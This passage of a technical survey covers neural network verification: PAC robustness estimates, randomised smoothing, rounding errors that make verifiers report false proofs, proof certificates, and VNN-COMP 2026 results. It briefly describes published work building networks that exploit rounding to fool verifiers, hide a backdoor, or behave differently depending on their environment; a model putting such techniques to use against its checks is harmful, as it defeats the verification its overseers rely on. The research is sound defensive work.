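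Even so, splitting takes too long to run on every image. The full method, ACE, runs it on a few dozen. For the others, it measures the mean and spread of 200 margins, estimates the local risk as if the margins followed a normal distribution, and corrects the estimate using the images for which it has both values. The results below are averages over 30 runs on a character classifier:

| Method | Images | Time | Local risk at most 10^−5 | At most 10^−10 | At most 10^−15 |
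|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 7,357 s | 96.7% | – | – |
| Splitting on every image | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| ACE, with splitting on 60 images | 800 | 6,878 s | 95.0% | 86.4% | 73.5% |

Plain sampling found no counterexamples at the two lowest thresholds. ACE's estimates also varied less between runs. At the threshold of 10^−5, their standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for plain sampling.

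According to ACE, about a fifth of the images have a local risk between 10^−15 and 10^−5. All of them have counterexamples nearby, yet each would pass a test of 13,809 random samples at least 87% of the time.

The PAC guarantee does not cover all of ACE's errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, 800 images are enough to estimate the robust share to within 4.8 percentage points with 95% confidence, if each image's local risk is known. For most images, ACE only predicts this risk, and the normal approximation becomes less accurate as the radius grows. The result also depends on how well the generator represents the inputs the network will receive.

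### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that random samples can support a guarantee against every small perturbation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced it for image classifiers in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer.

The guarantee works because a small shift of the input only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change abruptly, however irregular the original network is. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading class wins at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, its lead survives every shift of length less than

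σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Length here means the ordinary Euclidean distance.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and a small preliminary batch picks the leading class. If the classifier assigns this class to all of 13,809 further noisy copies, then p is at least 0.999 with 99.9999% confidence. The certified radius is 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77. For an image of 784 pixels, the L2 ball of this radius contains an L-infinity ball of radius 0.028.

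The confidence again concerns the draw of samples, but the certified property holds for every perturbation within the radius, not just for all but a fraction η of them. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still have a counterexample very close to the input, and deploying it without the noise and the vote gives no protection. Each smoothed prediction also takes many runs of the network.

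### Does a PAC guarantee help against an adversary?

One can set out the case against PAC robustness as an argument with three premises:

1. Robustness matters because someone may deliberately choose a harmful input.
2. Such a person searches for low margins and does not draw inputs at random.
3. A PAC guarantee limits only how often random inputs fail.

The guarantee therefore does not limit what an attacker can find. The third premise is true by definition. The PROVERO results support the second, since a standard attack found counterexamples at radii that the tool had accepted. The 784-input example also supports it, since one attack step succeeds where a random sample would face odds of 10^42 to one.

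Defenders of PAC methods can reject the first premise. No attacker chooses sensor noise or hardware faults, so an engineer needs a bound on how often they make the network fail. This reply holds if the sampled distribution matches the real disturbances, but independent uniform changes to every pixel often do not. Brighter lighting, for example, raises many pixel values together, which in the 784-input network would push the inputs towards the failing corner that independent noise practically never reaches. To rely on the guarantee, an engineer would have to measure the real noise and sample from that.

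PAC guarantees can also be defended as better than nothing where exact methods return no result. They still bound the probability of random failures, but the lack of an alternative does not make them evidence that a network resists attacks. Hashemi and colleagues support using them for segmentation, where deterministic methods cannot handle the number of inputs and outputs. The limit of exact methods depends on the network and the perturbation, and it has moved since DeepPAC appeared. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries on an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

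Li, Zhao and colleagues also argue that rare failures can be tolerated because noise injection and randomised smoothing can protect a network whose local risk is small enough. This answers the objection only if the deployed system uses one of these techniques. For smoothing, the samples must also come from the smoothed classifier's Gaussian noise distribution, because a low failure rate under uniform noise does not give a certified radius.

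A PAC guarantee should be treated as weak evidence of robustness when an unmodified network faces an adversary. Running an attack as well can find some adversarial inputs that random sampling misses, but a failed attack doesn't guarantee that none exist.

### SobolBox: a search without an error bound

SobolBox, the competition tool that reports the outcome of a search as a proof, has no η or δ. Its starting points form a Sobol sequence, which covers the region more evenly than random points would. It refines the most extreme outputs and searches for counterexamples around them.

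The search can find failures that random sampling would miss, but it does not give a failure rate. The formula for N does not apply because neither the Sobol points nor the later search points are independent random draws. Adding 13,809 uniform samples would provide a PAC guarantee, though not a proof.

In the competition results of Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox reported 59 proofs and one counterexample on LinearizeNN, the same totals as eight other tools, and received no penalty. The cGAN benchmark has five inputs and combines image generators with networks that evaluate their output. SobolBox received credit for nine proofs and ten counterexamples there, but was penalized for two incorrect results. Each penalty cancelled the points from 15 correct answers, so its score on this benchmark was negative.

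The counts suggest that both penalties concern queries for which other tools found real counterexamples. They do not show whether SobolBox reported these properties as proved or submitted invalid counterexamples. Its ninth credited proof is weaker evidence than it seems, because no other tool proved more than eight properties on this benchmark and a claimed proof counts as correct under the rules unless someone refutes it.

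SobolBox's perfect record on the 59 proved queries in LinearizeNN does not bound its rate of false proofs on other networks, because the competition did not draw those queries at random from a larger population. Even if it had, the formula for N would give only 95% confidence that at most about 5% of SobolBox's proofs in that population are false.

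## When a reported proof is wrong

A soundness theorem concerns an algorithm that computes with real numbers, but a user wants to know whether a particular network, running on a particular machine, can change its answer. The theorem may not settle this because the verifier rounds its numbers, its code may contain bugs, and the deployed network may compute differently from the model that the verifier analysed.

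### Rounding in the verifier

Computers usually store numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven. Near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8, so subtracting 1 or 2 from 100 million gives 100 million again.

This can change the sign of a margin. Take the variant of the example network with the constant 0.75, whose lowest margin is −0.25. Suppose that its last layer also adds C = 100,000,000 and subtracts it again, which has no effect in exact arithmetic. At the input (1, 0), where all three hidden neurons equal 1, the result in 32-bit arithmetic depends on the order of addition:

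| Order of addition | Computed margin |
|---|---|
| C − C − h1 − h2 + h3 + 0.75 | −0.25 (exact) |
| C − h1 − h2 − C + h3 + 0.75 | 1.75 |

In the order that gives 1.75, rounding removes h1 and h2 when they are added to C. Neither ever exceeds 2, so the computed margin is h3 + 0.75 on the whole square. A verifier that added in this order would report a proof, although the real margin is zero or less on about 23% of the square.

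In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors to build networks whose real robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier computed. They also hid a backdoor, which lets an attacker trigger a wrong answer, and the verifier missed it. Rounding is therefore a particular concern when the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

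PyRAT protects against these errors with outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. In the misleading order above, outward rounding bounds C − h1 − h2 between C − 16 and C, so the margin at (1, 0) lies between −14.25 and 1.75. This interval contains the exact value, so the verifier returns "unknown" instead of reporting a false proof.

This loosens the bounds, roughly doubles the arithmetic and memory needed, and requires PyRAT to run on a CPU. Switching to 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't rule them out, since the example works again with C = 10^17.

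### The network that actually runs

Outward rounding gives correct bounds on the network's exact margin, but the deployed network also rounds, so the margin it computes can fall outside those bounds. The original example network has an exact margin of at least 0.5 everywhere, but if the deployed program computes it as C + 1.5 + h3 − C − h1 − h2, it gets −2 at (1, 0). A verifier that cancels C first and rounds outward would correctly prove that the exact margin is positive, even though the program gives the wrong answer at that input.

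*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász et al., 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed program computes. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of their environment, such as the order and precision of the arithmetic, and behave differently as a result. The order of addition, for example, can vary with the hardware and software library. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable to these networks. The paper also argues that practical soundness takes much more computation.

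Isac and colleagues also note that current verifiers assume an ideal mathematical implementation of the network. A partial remedy is to prove that the margin always exceeds the deployed program's largest rounding error. This requires a reliable bound on that error, which is at least 2.5 in the example above.

### Bugs that nobody refutes

Testing can expose some bugs in a verifier. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has computed. If a bug set the upper bound on h1 to 1 in the example, about one random input in eight would reveal it, because h1 exceeds 1 on an eighth of the square. Testing could miss a bug that affects only a tiny region.

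The yearly competition also tests reported proofs, but a tool normally loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On hard queries this may never happen. One benchmark consists of 200 queries on small vision transformers, and its proposers removed most images for which an attack had found a counterexample. According to Ladner and colleagues, in 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN for 123. No tool refuted any of these proofs. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

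SoundnessBench addresses this with its planted counterexamples. The 2026 edition has 60 queries on two networks. Some of the properties hold, so a tool cannot succeed by rejecting everything:

| Tool | Proofs credited | Counterexamples credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
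| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs projected gradient descent and then computes linear bounds. It found no counterexamples, so the planted ones did evade a standard attack. CORA found none either, but it left those queries undecided instead of claiming a proof, as a sound verifier should. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the benchmark, and their tool still received a penalty.

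NeuralSAT's eight penalties are harder to interpret. α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 45 of the 60 properties. If those counterexamples are real, at most 15 properties hold. NeuralSAT received credit for proving 14, so at least seven of its penalties concern false properties. For each of these, NeuralSAT either claimed a proof or submitted an invalid counterexample, and the published tables do not show which.

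The same ambiguity affects the totals for the competition's main track:

| Tool | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate is an early version of a new tool, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Agate received credit for none of them, so its large total is weak evidence of false proofs. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect answers, 86 came from a single benchmark on sentence classification.

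CORA's only incorrect answer was on a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks. It was right on all 50 unsatisfiable formulas and 49 of the 50 satisfiable ones, so the error was on a property that is false.

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no incorrect answers. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its clean record is encouraging, but it shows only that no competitor refuted its answers. The organisers plan to explore scoring tools against known answers where these exist, so that detecting a wrong answer would no longer depend on another tool finding a counterexample.

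### Why the competition changed its tolerance rule

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. A tool may find a real violation very close to the boundary, while the organisers' software computes a slightly different output and finds none. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints slightly.

A tolerance could make two contradictory answers both look correct. Suppose the constant in the example network is 1.00005, which makes the lowest margin 0.00005. The network is robust, and a verifier can prove it. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the input (1, 0) counts as a counterexample, because its margin of 0.00005 is close enough to zero. A tolerance on the input causes the same problem, because it can admit the input (1.0001, 0), which has a margin of −0.00005 but lies just outside the square.

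Since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running neural networks, and classify the result:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any claimed proof.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool receives full points, but the counterexample cannot refute a proof.

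In the example, the tool that submits (1, 0) still receives its points and the other tool's proof still counts, so both can score on the same query. A near miss no longer leads to a penalty for a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a borderline counterexample might change category on another version or machine.

### How a solver can prove its answer

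A solver can support its answer with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that another program can verify. For a linear program without a solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that one exists. In the form that Isac and colleagues use, the linear program consists of equations whose right-hand sides are zero, together with lower and upper limits on the variables. It has no solution exactly when one can multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them so that the left-hand side is negative for all values within the limits, which contradicts the zero on the right. The solver can construct these multipliers as it solves the linear program.

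For the example network, with Marabou's variable s = h − a ≥ 0 for each ReLU, the equations are:

1. h1 − x1 − x2 − s1 = 0
2. h2 − x1 + x2 − s2 = 0
3. h3 − x1 − s3 = 0
4. m + h1 + h2 − h3 − 1.5 = 0

A violation requires m ≤ 0, and, as before, an "on" split adds s ≤ 0 and an "off" split adds h ≤ 0. Splitting on h1 and then h2 gives four cases, each with its own certificate:

| Case | Multipliers for equations 1 to 4 | Sum of the equations | Highest value of the left side |
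|---|---|---|---|
| h1 on, h2 on | −1, −1, 1, 1 | m + x1 + s1 + s2 − s3 − 1.5 = 0 | −0.5 |
| h1 on, h2 off | −1, 0, 1, 1 | m + x2 + h2 + s1 − s3 − 1.5 = 0 | −0.5 |
| h1 off, h2 on | 0, −1, 1, 1 | m − x2 + h1 + s2 − s3 − 1.5 = 0 | −0.5 |
| h1 off, h2 off | 0, 0, 0, 1 | m + h1 + h2 − h3 − 1.5 = 0 | −1.5 |

For instance, when both neurons are on, m, s1 and s2 are at most 0, x1 is at most 1, and s3 is at least 0. The left side is therefore at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and cannot equal zero.

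The complete proof is a tree with the splits as branching points and the certificates as leaves. A checker confirms that each split covers both the "on" and "off" cases, then recomputes each sum and confirms that it is negative. The checker does not search or solve linear programs, so it can be a much smaller program than the solver and can use exact fractions. If a bug or rounding error gives the solver wrong multipliers, the check fails, so the user does not receive a false proof.

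The user still has to trust the checker and the translation of the network into equations. Isac and colleagues cite a checker written in the theorem prover Imandra, which makes it possible to prove the checker correct. A certificate also doesn't show that the deployed network computes what the equations describe.

### Making proofs smaller

Real proofs are large because solvers also deduce new limits from the ReLUs, and each deduction needs its own justification. In the example, once h1 and h2 are on, a solver may deduce that h3 is on too. The certificate for that case needs only s3 ≥ 0, which always holds, so the proof can omit the deduction.

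Isac and colleagues find such deductions by working backwards from the leaves. The certificate uses a variable's upper limit if its coefficient in a leaf's sum is positive, and its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. If a limit used this way came from a deduction, the method keeps that deduction and examines its justification in the same way. It deletes everything it does not reach.

A further step uses the slack in each certificate to remove deductions the proof does not need. In the worked example, the left side is at most −2, and replacing one deduced limit with the original, weaker one raises this bound to −1. The bound is still negative, so the proof does not need that deduction. The method drops the deductions with the smallest effect first. Another version starts with those that rely on the most other deductions, since removing them may make more of the proof unnecessary.

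They tested the methods on six benchmarks with the proof-producing version of Marabou. The best one reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verification time on most benchmarks. The table shows averages for the version that considers other deductions, with proof size measured in lists of multipliers:

| Benchmark | Proof size | Checking time | Verification time |
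|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66 → 8 s | 266 → 288 s |
| MNIST images | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 s | 1,278 → 1,406 s |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 15.9 s |
| Wine classification | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 60.9 → 60.0 s |

On the MNIST networks, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. The checking times are for Marabou's built-in checker, and an independent checker's times could differ.

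Smaller proofs also save memory. With 16 gigabytes and a five-hour limit, the original version proved 82 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on 57. Deleting unused deductions eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proofs to 107. Using the slack as well lowered that number to between 96 and 104. The best tools in the 2026 competition proved 139 of 186 ACAS Xu queries, with less than two minutes per query, but the rules did not require certificates.

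One ACAS Xu query either failed the certificate check or ran out of memory, depending on the version. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability in the solver. A failed check is a reason not to rely on the solver's answer, but it does not mean that the property is false.

### Proofs that cover a smaller network

Some verifiers replace the network with a smaller one. For these, Elboher and colleagues propose adding a second proof, which shows that the smaller network's outputs include all those of the original. They develop this proof for CORA's method of removing neurons, which reduced the margin in the earlier example to 1.5 + h3 − e, with e between 0 and 4.

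The checker compares the remaining weights with the original ones. It also multiplies the ranges of h1 and h2 by their weights of −1 and confirms that the range of −e covers the result. Larger networks require this comparison layer by layer. Marabou can produce the other half of the proof by treating e as an additional input.

The solver first looks for a smaller network that is sufficiently precise, without producing certificates, and generates certificates only once the property holds on that network. Elboher and colleagues expect this to make proofs smaller, but the work is in progress and they report no implementation or measurements.

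### Methods that still lack certificates

Most verifiers produce no formal proofs, as Elboher and colleagues note. Marabou can produce them because it splits the problem into cases and settles each one with a linear program, but it must switch off some optimisations to do so. Isac and colleagues' framework does not yet support abstract interpretation. A checker would also have to confirm that each linear relaxation encloses the function it replaces. Boxes, zonotopes, approximate stars and the linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly all need this check.

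For ReLU networks, much of the information needed to check a proof already exists. The slopes α and multipliers β in α,β-CROWN determine its bounds, so a checker could in principle repeat the substitution with these values in exact arithmetic. Proof size would be a problem, because β-CROWN needed over 200,000 branches per query on one CIFAR-10 network and each closed branch would need its own values. Any cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver would also need proofs.

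Another approach is to prove a verifier's rules correct once, instead of certifying every answer. Elboher and colleagues describe a specialised programming language for defining verifiers based on abstract interpretation and certifying their soundness. This can catch a wrong formula for a relaxation, but a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic does not cover rounding when the verifier runs.

PAC methods cannot produce a certificate that covers every input, but anyone with access to the network can repeat their tests with new samples. The competition's organisers have a long-term goal of requiring certificates from tools that claim full proofs.

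## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

In most of the experiments described so far, a method's own developers chose the networks, time limits and rival tools. The yearly competition VNN-COMP runs many verifiers on the same queries. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and Ladner and colleagues ran them on 3,373 queries from 24 benchmarks in the main track. An extended track had six more benchmarks.

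### What the score measures

Each team chooses one of three cloud machines that cost the same to use. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU and fewer cores. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100, and any tool with a negative total receives zero. The highest possible score on the main track is therefore 2,400.

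The scaling gives every benchmark equal weight, so each answer counts for more on a benchmark with fewer queries. One answer adds 8.3 points to the final score on cersyve, which has 12 queries about safety certificates for controllers, but only 0.09 on safeNLP, which has 1,080 queries about sentence classification. A tool can score 100 on a benchmark without solving all of it. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on traffic sign recognition by finding counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, although no tool proved any of the 45. Answers within the time limit earn the same points regardless of speed.

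The large penalty discourages guessing, since guessing raises a tool's score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. But a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, so NeuralSAT's 86 wrong answers on safeNLP lost it only the 89 points its correct answers there would have earned. If it had answered "unknown" every time it was wrong, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third instead of fourth.

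An unrefuted claim can also change the scores of other tools. ACT's 200 reported proofs on small vision transformers set the maximum for that benchmark, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs earned 61.5 points instead of 100. On the first 30 queries, ACT took about one second each, including those where every other tool timed out. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that α,β-CROWN's developers found an earlier error on this benchmark, in Marabou's entry. Marabou passed the query to Gurobi, which could report no violation where the developers expected a counterexample.

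### The scores in 2026

The table shows the main-track results for the tools that best represent each method:

| Tool | Main method | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| vibecheck | Several methods combined | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
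| NeuralSAT | SMT search with linear bounds | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | An attack, then linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |

The four highest-ranked tools all combine fast bounds with a search over cases. The competition provides no evidence about merging neurons, because no team describes using it.

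Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University wrote vibecheck with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It combines linear bounds with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a GPU branch-and-bound solver. It matched or beat every other tool on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. It finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN, and more than half of that gap came from traffic signs, where vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. The two were closer on proofs alone, with vibecheck 35 behind.

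Two people with an AI assistant built Vibecheck, a competitive verifier, in two months, largely from published techniques. The competition ran only the complete tool, so its results cannot be used to determine which of those techniques mattered most.

### Where the methods differ

The differences between the methods are small on some benchmarks and very large on others. The table gives the number of properties proved, with a dash if the tool did not enter:

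| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 130 | 137 | 139 |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 50 | 39 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| lsnc_relu | 68 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Power grids (ml4acopf) | 62 | 60 | 34 | 45 | 16 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 127 | 125 | 88 | 104 | 93 | 0 | – |
| Hard certified-training cases | 27 | 22 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | – |
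| VGGNet16 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 0 | – | 0 |

ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes the leading tools. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 queries, which appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks, in under three seconds. Reluplex needed about 110 hours for this property in 2017, on older hardware.

SAT ReLU turns random 3-SAT formulas into verification queries, much like the hardness proof described earlier. It uses 100 formulas with between 2 and 100 variables each. The organisers know which half are satisfiable, so they know every correct answer in advance. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons. One output tests whether the formula is true, and the other rejects inputs that are not 0 or 1.

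NNV found all 50 satisfying assignments but proved none of the unsatisfiable cases. The encoding is particularly hard for exact star sets because the network needs at least one ReLU that switches within each input's range to reject values between 0 and 1. These ReLUs split each of the v input ranges separately, so an exact analysis produces at least 2^v stars, more than a million for 20 variables. Branch and bound avoids most of this work by ruling out many cases together.

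NeuralSAT, which is modelled on SAT solvers, proved all 50 unsatisfiable cases, but so did α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, CORA and a newer tool, Bright. On the last unsatisfiable formula in the list, PyRAT took 0.35 seconds, α,β-CROWN 0.58, NeuralSAT 10.6 and nnenum 81.4. SuperSimple received credit for 31 of the 50 without splitting, though it also gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark. The results on formulas of this size therefore do not show that clause learning has an advantage over other kinds of search.

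The lsnc_relu benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a simulated drone. The verifier has to show that a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the system is from its target, behaves as stability requires throughout a ring-shaped set of states. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck decided all 80 queries, but no other tool proved any, even though the network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. The time limit averaged under 30 seconds per query, so other tools might have proved some with more time.

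The power-grid networks contain sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions, which cannot be split into exactly linear pieces. The two leaders' advantage over PyRAT and NNV is much larger on these networks than on ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN includes GenBaB, which chooses split points for such functions, but the competition did not test the tool without it.

### How many queries are easy

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline to measure how well simple techniques perform. It computes linear bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and it ran without a GPU.

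SuperSimple answered 1,551 queries correctly (46%). It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the counterexamples in the competition are therefore easy to find, while most of the proofs require more than a single pass of linear bounds. Because a counterexample earns as many points as a proof, these easy counterexamples make the scores a weaker measure of proof methods. On safeNLP, for example, SuperSimple scored 76.2 by finding all 662 known counterexamples and proving 161 of the 418 properties that the leaders proved.

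SafeNLP accounts for almost a third of all queries. Without it, SuperSimple's share falls to 32%, compared with 91% for α,β-CROWN. Technical problems may have lowered SuperSimple's total, so the share of easy queries may be somewhat higher than 32%. SuperSimple returned no correct answers on eight benchmarks, including an aircraft-maintenance benchmark on which seven other tools solved every query. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude queries that plain CROWN could prove, which partly explains why SuperSimple proved none there.

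On the malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries. Kaulen argues that a benchmark this easy is of limited use for measuring further progress. α,β-CROWN decided every query on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, so most of what we can learn about where the leading method still fails comes from the other 11.

### Why a tool's rank is not its method's rank

NNV, n2v and nnenum all use star sets, but finished fifth, eighth and eleventh overall. Nnenum ranked lowest of the three but proved the most ACAS Xu properties, with 139 compared with 130 for NNV and 80 for n2v. Its overall score was low partly because it ran without a GPU, entered only about half of the benchmarks and lost nearly all of its safeNLP points to penalties. Vibecheck, which shares developers with nnenum, also includes star sets.

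Coverage affects the ranking too. Bright, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, finished seventh with 1000.5 points, behind NNV's 1149.5. Bright supports only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, and it averaged 91 points over the 11 benchmarks it entered, while NNV averaged about 61 over 19. Neither the totals nor the averages prove which method is better, because NNV entered more benchmarks and Bright could skip those that did not suit it.

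The ranks have also changed from year to year:

| Tool | 2024 (8 tools) | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | – | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Marabou | 3 | – | – |

NeuralSAT rose from last place to second in a year without changing its basic method, then fell to fourth. The 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues and the 2026 report list the same version of its code. If that entry is up to date, NeuralSAT fell only because the benchmarks and competitors changed.

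Hardware has become more important. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place all ran on the machine without a GPU. In 2026, the top eight all ran on GPU machines. PyRAT switched to a GPU machine between 2025 and 2026 and stayed third.

Familiarity with the benchmarks may also help. Judging by their names, 15 of the 24 date from 2024 or earlier, so developers have had time to adapt their tools to them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven, including lsnc_relu. NeuralSAT's developers say they do not tune their tool for individual benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as a goal for future competitions.

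None of this accounts for α,β-CROWN's lead, which it has held for three years on changing benchmarks. This lead is strong evidence that linear bounds with branch and bound can work well on many kinds of networks. The smaller differences further down the table are weak evidence about the underlying methods. A fair comparison of two methods would require implementing both in the same tool, tuning them with equal effort and running them on the same hardware.

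### Large networks and small regions

VGGNet16 classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, which might suggest that verification now scales to networks of that size. But the difficulty also depends on the input region and on how the proposers selected the queries:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all pixels; radius not stated | 18 of 18 proved |
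| TLLVerifyBench | up to 67 million | 2 | Each input from −2 to 2 | all 32 decided |
| MetaRoom | up to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 decided |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 proved by α,β-CROWN |
| lsnc_relu | 275 | 6 | Rings of drone states | all 80 decided, by two tools |

On VGGNet16, α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds for 15 of the properties and more than 17 minutes for each of the other three. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved the same 15 but not the other three. Those 15 probably needed little or no splitting. Some may let only a few pixels vary, but a property that lets every pixel vary can also be easy to verify if the radius is small enough to leave most neurons stable. Without the radius, these results do not show that the network is robust to changes of a useful size.

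Regions in the MetaRoom benchmark can be very small. Its networks recognise objects in rooms as a camera moves, for example by 0.01 millimetres, or turns, for example by 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera would normally move much further. The queries also replace the images seen during the movement with a box that contains all of them, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce.

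A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify without knowing the input region, the number of inputs and how the queries were selected. The networks in TLLVerifyBench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs each. SobolBox, which runs the network at many points without analysing its layers, got the maximum score on this benchmark. The small vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGGNet16, but their benchmark excludes easy queries and allows every pixel to change.

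Another benchmark, relusplitter, shows the effect of unstable neurons by rewriting networks to have more of them while still computing the same function. Queries on the rewritten networks are harder to decide, and their time limit is three times as long.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

The hard certified-training cases use image classifiers trained to be both accurate and provably robust. The perturbation radius is 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries, and vibecheck solved 33.

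This percentage comes from queries chosen to be harder than those for typical images. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 queries. He then chose 60 queries for the benchmark, including 18 that had timed out and another 18 that had taken more than 100 seconds. The average limit in the competition was only 360 seconds.

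Even a few timeouts can make it impossible to say which of two networks is more robust. Kaulen's tests included an ordinary and a wider version of a seven-layer classifier at radius 2/255:

| Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts | Possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The ordinary network has the higher proven score, but the wider one may be robust on more images. Only a verifier that decides more of the remaining queries could show which is more robust.

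### Whether NNV's image proofs are deterministic

NNV proved 93 properties on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet, more than PyRAT on both. The published results do not include which mode NNV used, but there are several reasons to suspect it was the conformal mode. If so, these answers are only probabilistic guarantees, although the competition counts them as proofs.

These networks have millions of parameters, and the proposers had already removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove. Yet NNV proved none of the 25 properties that the leading tools proved on much smaller fully connected image classifiers. In Tumlin and colleagues' own tests, its approximate star method proved no properties on another set of convolutional image classifiers. NNV's times on TinyImageNet were unusually uniform. It took roughly 29 to 39 seconds per proved property, while PyRAT took 8 to 98 seconds. Conformal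 inference would produce this pattern because its running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an input. An approximate star analysis that does a fixed amount of work might produce it too, so the evidence is not conclusive.

α,β-CROWN and vibecheck also proved all 80 of the TinyImageNet properties, so there is little reason to doubt NNV's answers there. The doubt is whether NNV itself had a proof. The proofs on the two benchmarks contributed about 103 points to its score. Without them it would have had about 1,047, slightly less than CORA.
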